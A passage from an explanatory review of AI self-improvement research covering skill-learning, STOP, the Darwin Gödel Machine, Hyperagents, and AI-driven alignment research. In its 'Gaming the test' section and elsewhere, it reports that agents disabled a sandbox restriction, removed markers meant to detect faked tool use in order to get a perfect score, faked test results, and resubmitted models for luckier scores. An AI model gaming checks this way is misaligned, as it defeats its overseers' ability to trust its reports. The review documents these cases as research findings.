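Learning a meta-prompt took 12 to 15 rounds and cost about $30 to $70 for each group of tasks. A series of six game attempts took about 45 percent longer with the meta-prompt than without learning, and the models processed nearly twice as much text. Lou and colleagues found similar strategies when they repeated the process with a different meta-agent.

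### MetaSkill-Evolve: improving the procedure that improves skills

Meta-TTL never changes the procedure that proposes new meta-prompts. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this restriction in *MetaSkill-Evolve* by letting the improvement procedure revise itself. Their system searches along several branches, each with a skill for the task and five files on how to improve skills. The files cover how to diagnose a failure, find relevant earlier edits, decide how many new versions to try, propose an edit, and carry it out. These files have the same format as the task skill, much as Lenat stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same form as its other concepts.

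A fast loop improves the task skill. It finds the example on which the skill did worst, uses the five files to write up to three new versions of the skill, and tests them on other examples. A new version can be developed further only if it beats the one it came from. After every second round, a slow loop treats the recent history of edits as a failed task and uses the five files to rewrite all five files themselves.

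The slow loop aims to raise what Wang and colleagues call meta-productivity, the average improvement from one version of a skill to the next. Let *U*(*s*) be the score of skill *s*, and suppose the improvement procedure *m* produces *K* new versions of it, *s*′₁ to *s*′ₖ. Then:

*P*(*m* | *s*) = the expected value of [(*U*(*s*′₁) − *U*(*s*)) + … + (*U*(*s*′ₖ) − *U*(*s*))] / *K*

Suppose skill A scores 60 percent and its new versions score 59, 60 and 61. Skill B scores 50 percent, but its new versions score 53, 54 and 55. Meta-productivity is zero for A and four points for B, so B may be the better one to work on. The system considers meta-productivity when it chooses a branch, but by default it gives the current score twice as much weight, so it would still pick A if it had chosen both equally often before.

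Wang and colleagues tested the system on questions about office documents (OfficeQA), questions that need web search (SealQA), and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). They used Google's Gemma-4 31B for every step and kept its weights fixed.

| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78% | 29.17% | 92.31% |
| Skill written by people, never changed | 36.09% | 29.41% | 90.38% |
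| Fast loop only | 48.94% | 37.21% | 92.31% |
| Both loops | 55.32% | 45.26% | 94.23% |

The paper attributes the difference between the last two rows, 6.38 points on OfficeQA and 8.05 on SealQA, to the slow loop. However, the version with only the fast loop also tried just one new skill at a time and couldn't borrow ideas from other branches, so the slow loop may not account for the whole difference. The ALFWorld percentages fit a test of 52 tasks, in which case the gain there is a single task.

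The six-point gain is also weak evidence because scores differ so much between similar runs. With both loops on but no borrowing between branches, the OfficeQA score fell to 39.84 percent, far below the fast loop alone. A separate run with one more round and one more rewrite of the five files scored 48.94 percent, the same as the fast loop alone.

The improvement also didn't build up over time. Wang and colleagues ran the system for 6, 12 and 24 rounds, rewriting the five files three times in each run, and the OfficeQA scores were 48.94, 41.35 and 39.84 percent respectively. They suggest that when rewrites are far apart, the files become outdated and lead to edits that overwrite good work. The system also adopts rewritten files without first testing whether they produce better skills, whereas Meta-TTL tests each new meta-prompt before adopting it. Skipping this test seems risky, given how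 badly GPT-5.4 judged skills by reading them.

### New tasks and other models

Written knowledge about how to learn carries over to new tasks, at least similar ones. Meta-TTL's gains on unfamiliar games and websites are the best evidence. But Lou and colleagues learned a separate meta-prompt for games, websites and customer service, and did not test whether the games prompt helps with websites. Much of the games prompt covers details such as which verbs a game will accept. The three general strategies might transfer further, but so far the result is more like a good method for one school subject than the far transfer that brain training failed to produce in people.

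A comparison with GEPA, another method of improving prompts, shows that advice specific to the training games transfers less well to new ones. GEPA's meta-prompt contained a walkthrough of *Detective*, one of the training games, including which doors lead to instant death. With the same small meta-agent, GEPA's prompt scored 0.198 on new games, while Meta-TTL's more general advice scored 0.232.

Skills learned from one model's experience can also help other models. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, used records from a model with 35 billion weights to write skills that improved a 122-billion-weight model by as much as 57.65 points on questions about tables. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGen*, also found that skills drawn from one model's attempts helped others. Huang and colleagues had more mixed results. A spreadsheet skill based on GPT-5.4's attempts helped all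 six models they tested, but one based on the attempts of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B made GPT-5.4 slightly worse.

How much a model gains from a skill file depends on what it can make of the text. The same GPT-5.4 skill added 1.8 points for one model and 9.5 for another. This fits the 2017 post, even though loading a skill from a file looks like the uploading of knowledge that the post ruled out.

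### What fixed weights prevent

In SkillsBench, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9 percent of the tasks when given skills written by people, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 passed without them. Written knowledge can thus make up for a weaker model. But GLM 5.1 passed 58.4 percent with the same skills, so the gap must come from how well each model can use them. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B did worse with some spreadsheet skills because they led it to attempt procedures too complicated for it to carry out reliably.

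Writing more doesn't solve the problem. In SkillsBench, skills of standard length added 21.5 points, while exhaustive ones added only 0.7. An agent that keeps adding to its notes must therefore decide what to leave out, and choose the right skill from a growing library. Li and colleagues supplied relevant skills for each task, which made that choice easier. Dong and colleagues have designed a test of newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, in which agents must choose from a whole library, but they had no results as of November 2026.

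Written instructions can sometimes improve a model more than changing its weights does. Lou and colleagues gave their learned meta-prompt to a small model, Qwen3-8B, which served as both actor and meta-agent. Its score on new games rose from 0.094 to 0.201, while the best of three methods that retrained the model between attempts reached 0.157. With only three attempts per game, retraining had very little data to learn from, but a single written sentence could stop the model from repeating a mistake.

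Retraining may work better than loading a written skill when there is much more experience to learn from. An agent that loads a skill is like DD on the day he learned SF's method for remembering digits. It has the explanation, but its weights don't change no matter how often it uses the skill.

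## Agents that rewrite their own code and their method of improvement

A written skill changes the information a language-model agent can use. The agent's scaffold also contains code that determines how it works, such as how many answers it gets from the model and which one it keeps. A model that can program can rewrite this code, including the part that makes the improvements.

### A program that improves programs

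*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver receives another program and a function that scores it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, the researchers could run it on itself.

To do this, they needed a way to score improvers. Let *I*(*u*, *s*) be what improver *I* returns when it receives program *s* and scoring function *u*. A good improver returns good programs, so its own score is:

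*û*(*I*) = the average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*)) over a set of tasks

The original improver, *I*₀, then works on its own code:

*I*₁ = *I*₀(*û*, *I*₀)

In the next round *I*₁ rewrites itself, so anything that made it a better improver can help to produce *I*₂.

The main task was to find a hidden rule about strings of ten bits from labeled examples, a few of which had wrong labels. The rule checks whether an odd number of certain bits are 1s. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new examples rose over the first three rounds. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five tasks it had not been developed for. On 3-SAT, where a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent. On assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent.

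With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, the improver got worse as it rewrote itself. GPT-3.5 had started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65 percent against 61, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more elaborate programs that ran out of time. But as with the models that wrote spreadsheet skills, being better at the task did not make GPT-3.5 better at improving. Only 12 percent of its runs led to a gain of at least 3 percent. It often had a reasonable idea and then implemented it badly.

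GPT-4's ideas were mostly standard search methods. In beam search, for example, the improver keeps several of the best versions and develops each further. These methods were presumably in GPT-4's training data, and its contribution was to apply them to a program that calls a language model. Researchers had used beam search similarly in a method called Tree of Thoughts, but published it after GPT-4's training data ended.

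### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite could spoil later rounds. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept an archive of agents instead. The system tests its rewrites on programming tasks and doesn't need the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required.

Each agent is a Python program around a language model with fixed weights. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

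1. It chooses a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, and so are agents with fewer working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140 on one of the benchmarks.
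5. The system adds every agent that still works to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

If an agent solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to:

1 / [1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))] × 1 / (1 + *n*)

For an agent that solves 50 percent and has four offspring, this is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. For an agent that solves 40 percent and has none, it is about 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to become a parent. An agent that looks mediocre can therefore lead to a good one. The line that produced the best agent on one benchmark included two versions that did worse than their parents.

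That benchmark was SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. A leading human-designed agent for the same model scored 51 percent on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The changes were ordinary good engineering. The agents learned to view only part of a file and to replace specific text without rewriting everything around it. They also learned to reject solutions that changed only the tests, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one.

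### How much self-modification contributed

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents got better at programming but never made any of the changes themselves. The Polyglot scores here are for the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
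| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the system gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because one poor edit made the next ones harder. The system gained 19 points on SWE-bench when the agent making the improvements stayed fixed, and 11 more when improved agents took over that job, so most of the progress did not depend on the improver getting better.

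Even the 11 points may not all come from better improvers, because extra computation may have helped. The full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version in which the original agent made every change. A more direct sign of better improvers is that 51.3 percent of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in the other version. A success rate of about half is a large advance on Lenat's Eurisko, which caused a bug every time it changed its control loop.

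Some of the improvements also helped other models. The SWE-bench agent was developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19 percent for the first agent. But the Polyglot agent, developed with o3-mini, raised the scores of the two Claude models by little more than one point each. Changing the model improved the Polyglot score more than rewriting the scaffold did. The first agent solved 35.6 percent of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the final agent, after 80 rounds of rewriting, solved fewer with o3-mini.

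### Gaming the test

Both systems sometimes raised their scores without doing what the researchers wanted. In STOP, one program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code calculated its accuracy as more than 1,000 percent. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on calls to the model, programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 rewrites of the original improver, and 0.42 percent of these turned off a restriction on what generated code could do. An explicit warning made no clear difference to that rate. In the accompanying comments, GPT-4 typically gave efficiency as the reason for turning off the restriction.

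The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar when its makers tried to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as text without running anything, and could then report that its tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers' code added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, it had faked the tool use. One agent got a perfect score after two changes by removing the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. Another agent, which actually reduced the fault, scored 1.67 out of 2.

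The perfect score resembles the high worth of Eurisko's credit-claiming rule H59. The gaming occurred even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents in this experiment. Agents gamed the check more often when the code was visible.

### Why the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on coding

The Darwin Gödel Machine measures how well an agent fixes other people's code, on the assumption that an agent that does this well will also be better at changing its own code. This is plausible because both are programming tasks. If the agent were tested on writing poetry instead, it could improve a lot without getting better at editing its own Python code.

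Even in coding, an agent can be good at the task without being good at improving itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants, similar to MetaSkill-Evolve's meta-productivity.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a step that no agent can improve. In that step, o1 decides what to change by following human-written instructions about coding agents. A better agent can carry out o1's suggestion more reliably, but it doesn't choose the suggestion.

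### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first released March 2026) removed both restrictions and put two agents into a single editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent can change anything in the program, including its own code. At the start, the task agent only passes the task to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier versions, and the number of rounds left. The system keeps an archive, as before.

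On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. This is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, although nobody had designed the new system for coding. The researchers then ran it on two other kinds of task together. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on rewards for walking forward, but in the final test it had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on the final tests.

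| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review make the progress look larger than it was. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and tossing a coin for each paper would score about 0.5. The comparison with the version that people had adapted by hand is more informative. Hyperagents did slightly better on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. So the system roughly matched the hand-adapted version without needing people to adapt it, which is a substantial result. In the robot test,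 its agents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while many agents from the hand-adapted version only made it stand tall.

The meta agent also invented new ways of working. It wrote a performance tracker, which saves every version's score and compares the average of the latest scores with the average of the ones before. This shows whether a series of changes is helping. It also wrote a persistent memory, where it stores explanations and plans for later rounds.

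According to one entry in this memory, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63 percent, but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced and scored 61 percent. The entry included a proposal to combine their strengths. According to a later entry, a change had gone too far, because accuracy had fallen to 52 percent and the agent was accepting 94 percent of papers. The next version therefore gave specific grounds for rejection and rejected borderline papers by default. As in Meta-TTL, the process is close to guessing and criticism.

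### Does a better method of improving carry over?

A meta agent that has learned something general about improvement should help with a task it has never seen. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave programs that had developed on paper review and robot rewards a new task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze each meta agent so that it could change the task agent but not itself, and allowed 50 rounds.

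The original meta agent had a median gain of zero, while the experienced programs gained 0.63. The researchers moved the two parts separately to find out which was responsible. An experienced meta agent working on the original task agent gained 0.62, while an experienced task agent with the original meta agent gained only 0.10. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the improvement procedure. Programs from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new task.

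This is better evidence of transferable meta-knowledge than MetaSkill-Evolve, in which further rounds did not improve the results. But the transferred knowledge may be fairly basic. The original task agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain may come from a meta agent that had learned to notice and correct such failures.

The advantage also shrank with more time. When the researchers let the meta agents continue changing themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced programs reached 0.64 and a program starting from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experience made the system improve sooner, but there is little sign that it raised the level it could eventually reach. When the researchers started from a good grader designed by people, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose modestly, from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

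### What would show real recursion?

To show that a system has become better at improving itself, researchers need more evidence than a better final agent. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (October 2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers provide that evidence. They searched a preprint archive for papers on recursive self-improvement and found 114 that reported results from running an improvement loop. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

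Chen and colleagues look for evidence from a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting program and budget, then compare what each produces on tasks not used in the search. Without a common starting point, it is hard to tell a better improver from a starting program that is easier to improve. Suppose any improver would gain 0.1 from program A and 0.8 from program B. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one will look eight times as good although the two are equal.

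Of the 90 papers, 26 claimed a better improver. Of those, 23 included some comparison related to the improver, but only four reported a swap test with matched budgets. STOP, one of the four, found that the rewritten improver did better with GPT-4 and worse with the weaker models. MetaRSI, another of the four, copied one system and improved the copies separately. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the updated improver added 7.2 to the other. This result is good evidence for one step of recursion. Researchers would have to repeat the test with later improvers to show that the advantage keeps growing.

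The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison shows that letting the improver change was useful over a whole run. It is not a swap test, because the version with a fixed improver worked on different agents from the full system. Chen and colleagues rejected the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* because the task agent was transferred along with the meta agent. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* answers this objection by reporting the result for the meta agent alone, though an equal number of rounds does not guarantee an equal amount of computation.

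Luck can also look like improvement, as in Wu and colleagues' simulation. Suppose an agent can solve 20 percent of tasks and a loop proposes 99 changes, none of which helps. If each version's score on 60 tasks varies independently by chance, the loop will accept about four changes on average, and the reported score will rise to about 33 percent. On new tasks, the agent would still score about 20 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the Polyglot tasks used during its search and 16.5 on the full benchmark, so most of its gain was real.

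Only 60 percent of the 90 papers tested the final system on tasks not used to choose it, and 22 percent tested the results of at least two runs of the whole loop. The true figures may be lower. An AI assistant first classified the papers, and when it disagreed with a human reader, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In a random sample that people checked, the figures were 45 and 14 percent. The count of four for comparisons of improvers is more reliable because an independent reader checked those separately.

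### What stayed outside the loop

None of the three systems could change everything that determined its progress.

| System | What it could rewrite | What its makers kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | The model's weights, the tasks and how to score them |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | The weights, the diagnosis step, the choice of parents and the benchmark |
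| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The weights, the tasks and tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

People also supplied the computing power. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and nothing the agents learned could get them more computing time. Zhang and colleagues note that their system could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

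Other systems do change the weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and places 340 in a category where a model learns from data, rewards or teaching signals it generates itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that such training works where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, and gets worse where it can't. In one self-play experiment they describe, the share of answers accepted by the model's own judge rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent.

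MetaRSI and another 2026 system, ECG-RSI, go further by changing the data and training pipelines that produce a model. In ECG-RSI, three rounds of changes reduced the error rate on the problems that guided them from 39.6 to 21.3 percent. The gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and scores on three of them fell in the last round. Each gain was less than a quarter of the one before, a steeper decline than in Chalmers's example of machines that keep improving but never get far. Three rounds are too few to establish a trend, but the gains showed no sign of accelerating, even though the system changed what its model learned from.

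MASS reported another of the four swap tests, comparing two generations of a model as designers of workflows for the same tasks. The later generation got better grades from AI judges, but results were about the same on two benchmarks that a computer could check.

A fixed test protects a system against wrongly judging that it has improved, but the system can then improve only at what the test measures. A robot-learning system accepted new skills over 123 rounds without ever completing its target task. Its test counted an object as reached if the robot came within a certain distance, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. People had to repair the system about twice for every skill it accepted.

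In 14 of the 90 papers, the system could change its own tests or grading criteria, and eight of those papers reported no fixed outside standard for such changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also replaces its graders as it improves, but it first checks each new grader against fixed answers or human labels. But the panel that judged its mathematical proofs included its own grader. The system beat a prover designed by people when that grader was included, but the two were about equal without it, at 4.03 and 4.08.

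## AI systems that do AI research

The agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine could not retrain their language model, but the companies that develop the leading models train new ones all the time. Their existing models now do a growing share of this work, so people and AI agents together improve the next model.

Such research combines the two ways of becoming smarter. A proposed training method is a piece of knowledge, and it becomes part of a model's learning procedure when the company trains the model with it. The process resembles the one in Good's argument, in which each machine designs its successor, except that people still do part of the designing.

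### Which work AI does and which people do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of Claude's part in the company's research. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and tests and installs a solution with no person involved. In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records, so it indicates who did the work but not how much faster the work went.

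OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents working on their own. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months.

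Of the tasks in AI research, AI has changed coding the most. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't make them eight times as productive, because coding is only part of their job. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, doing it eight times as fast would cut the time for the whole job to 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56 percent of what it was. Someone also has to check the extra code, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

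People also remain necessary for the most valuable research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside in 2026. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to its page *Our latest work*.

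### Ten faults with a test for each

AI does much better when a computer can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault the researchers supplied three to five benchmarks, and the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked as follows:

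1. Four agents survey the published methods.
2. Five others work in parallel. Each proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores it.
5. The agent posts the score and the code on a shared forum and starts again, for up to 48 hours.

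A method's score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closes. If the original model scores 40 out of 100 and the new version scores 70, the method has closed half the gap. The program combines these results with a geometric mean, so closing 90 percent of one gap and 10 percent of another counts as 30 percent, rather than the 50 percent an ordinary average would give. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero overall. The program also disqualifies any method that makes the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

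For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in almost all the audits in which another AI tried to provoke the fault in conversation. Gains did not carry over when the agents worked on only one benchmark, so the variety of benchmarks, which people had chosen, was essential.

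The comparison with human researchers covered seven of the faults. Twenty-eight people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent.

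However, the people had one attempt and never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents' figure is the highest score among about 150 methods. The highest of 150 noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison between human and artificial researchers. It mainly shows that making 150 low-effort guesses with feedback worked better than making a few careful ones without it.

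An experiment from April 2026 compared AI agents with human researchers at training a model without correct labels to perform as well as one trained with them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two researchers closed 23 percent of the performance gap in a week. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that nine agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents spent perhaps ten times as many hours as the people did, but a laboratory can afford that at $22 an hour.

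The agents' ideas came mostly from published research. Of their methods for correcting the tendency to give in to users, 98 percent were versions of one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, but both groups had read the same literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Removing the forum reduced it from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that the agents, like people, depended on what other researchers had found.

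The researchers also found that some agents tried to raise their scores by cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

The small models became better behaved but not smarter, and the agents doing the research did not change. Another experiment came closer to a model building its successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was working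 directly towards that audit, whereas Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes. Even so, a model with a good test can apparently improve one more capable than itself.

### Choosing what to study

Researchers also have to decide which question is worth months of work, and no benchmark can score that decision in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can make this decision. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one to the other, and models have to predict which one the researcher preferred.

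Fable 5 did best, with 60 percent correct. No other model did clearly better than chance, not even newer ones such as Kimi K3 and Opus 5. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77 percent. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score about 40 to 60 percent, so the differences between these models may be luck. But there is little sign that models are getting better at the task as they improve at mathematics and programming.

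The human figure also needs careful interpretation. Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53 percent of pairs. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent among judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident, and it reached 77 percent only on the pairs selected for the benchmark. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the online post *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so when a model disagreed with the experts, the model may have been right.

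However, superior taste can't explain some of the models' mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also preferred proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on 18 pairs written for the same question. The models had been judging how well each proposal fulfilled its assignment rather than whether the research was worth doing.

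Poor judgment of this kind does little harm when tests are quick. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent didn't need to know which of its ideas would work, because it could test each one with half an hour of training. If each test took a week and the agents could run only one at a time, 150 tests would take almost three years, and the order of the tests would matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues expect this problem in fixing faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days. They worry that progress on such faults will fall behind progress in capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

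OpenAI's tests of self-improvement also favour work with a clear score. In November 2026, OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet the "High" threshold for self-improvement. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists five tests. The model has to find out why an experiment failed, write faster code for a chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model, and do well in machine-learning competitions. A model could pass all five without having to choose a research question.

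### When does each improvement speed up the next?

Better researchers make faster progress unless the problems get harder at the same rate. A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work a given computer can do with it, and let *R* be the total research effort so far. Suppose that:

*S* = *R*^(*r*)

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. Now suppose AI does all the research, and the effort it supplies each month is proportional to *S*. The workforce is then twice as productive during each doubling as during the one before. Dividing the extra effort by the extra productivity gives the time a doubling takes, as a multiple of the previous one:

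2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 29.3 months |

With *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 58 months in total. Real software would reach some limit first, but progress would keep accelerating until then. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, so the software still improves without limit, but more and more slowly. Chalmers's chip designers, whose doublings took half as long each time, are the extreme case in which research never gets harder.

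The condition Cunningham and colleagues proposed for self-sustaining progress is equivalent to this one. In this model, a 1 percent rise in *S* raises the rate at which researchers add to *S* by 2 − 1/*r* percent, which is more than 1 percent only if *r* is above 1. In September 2026 they judged that the loop was too weak to sustain itself but getting stronger, which corresponds to an effective *r* that is below 1 and rising. The value may be low because ideas are quickly getting harder to find, or because AI does too little of the research for its improvement to matter much. In the second case, *r* would look higher as AI took over more of the work.

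### Computing power and experiments

The model assumes that a workforce twice as good gets twice as much done. But AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and thinking faster doesn't give them more. Deutsch made a similar point about science in general. AI experiments differ from his examples because they are computations, so more chips or more efficient software can speed them up.

Estimates vary widely for how many times faster everyone would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about five. It puts the figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around eight. Anthropic's estimate implied about forty, which the post rejects as far too high.

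We can put these guesses into the returns model by making effective research effort proportional to *S*^(*b*) instead of *S*. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − *b*) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1/*b*. If working five times as fast doubles progress, then 5^(*b*) = 2, so *b* is about 0.43 and *r* must exceed 2.3. If doubling progress requires working eight times as fast, *r* must exceed 3, and if it requires working forty times as fast, *r* must exceed 5.3. With *r* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.43, each doubling takes about 18 percent longer than the last, so a bottleneck in computing power can make progress slow down when it would otherwise accelerate.

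This calculation is probably too pessimistic. The guesses concern overall progress, part of which comes from larger training runs, so progress in software alone may respond more strongly to faster work. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Better researchers also choose better experiments. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring this judgment, describes it as a multiplier on computing power because it leads to the right experiment sooner. If one researcher's experiments succeed one time in ten and another's one time in fifty, the first gets five times as many successes from the same computers. The results from TASTE suggest that models did not yet have this advantage in mid-2026, at least in safety research.

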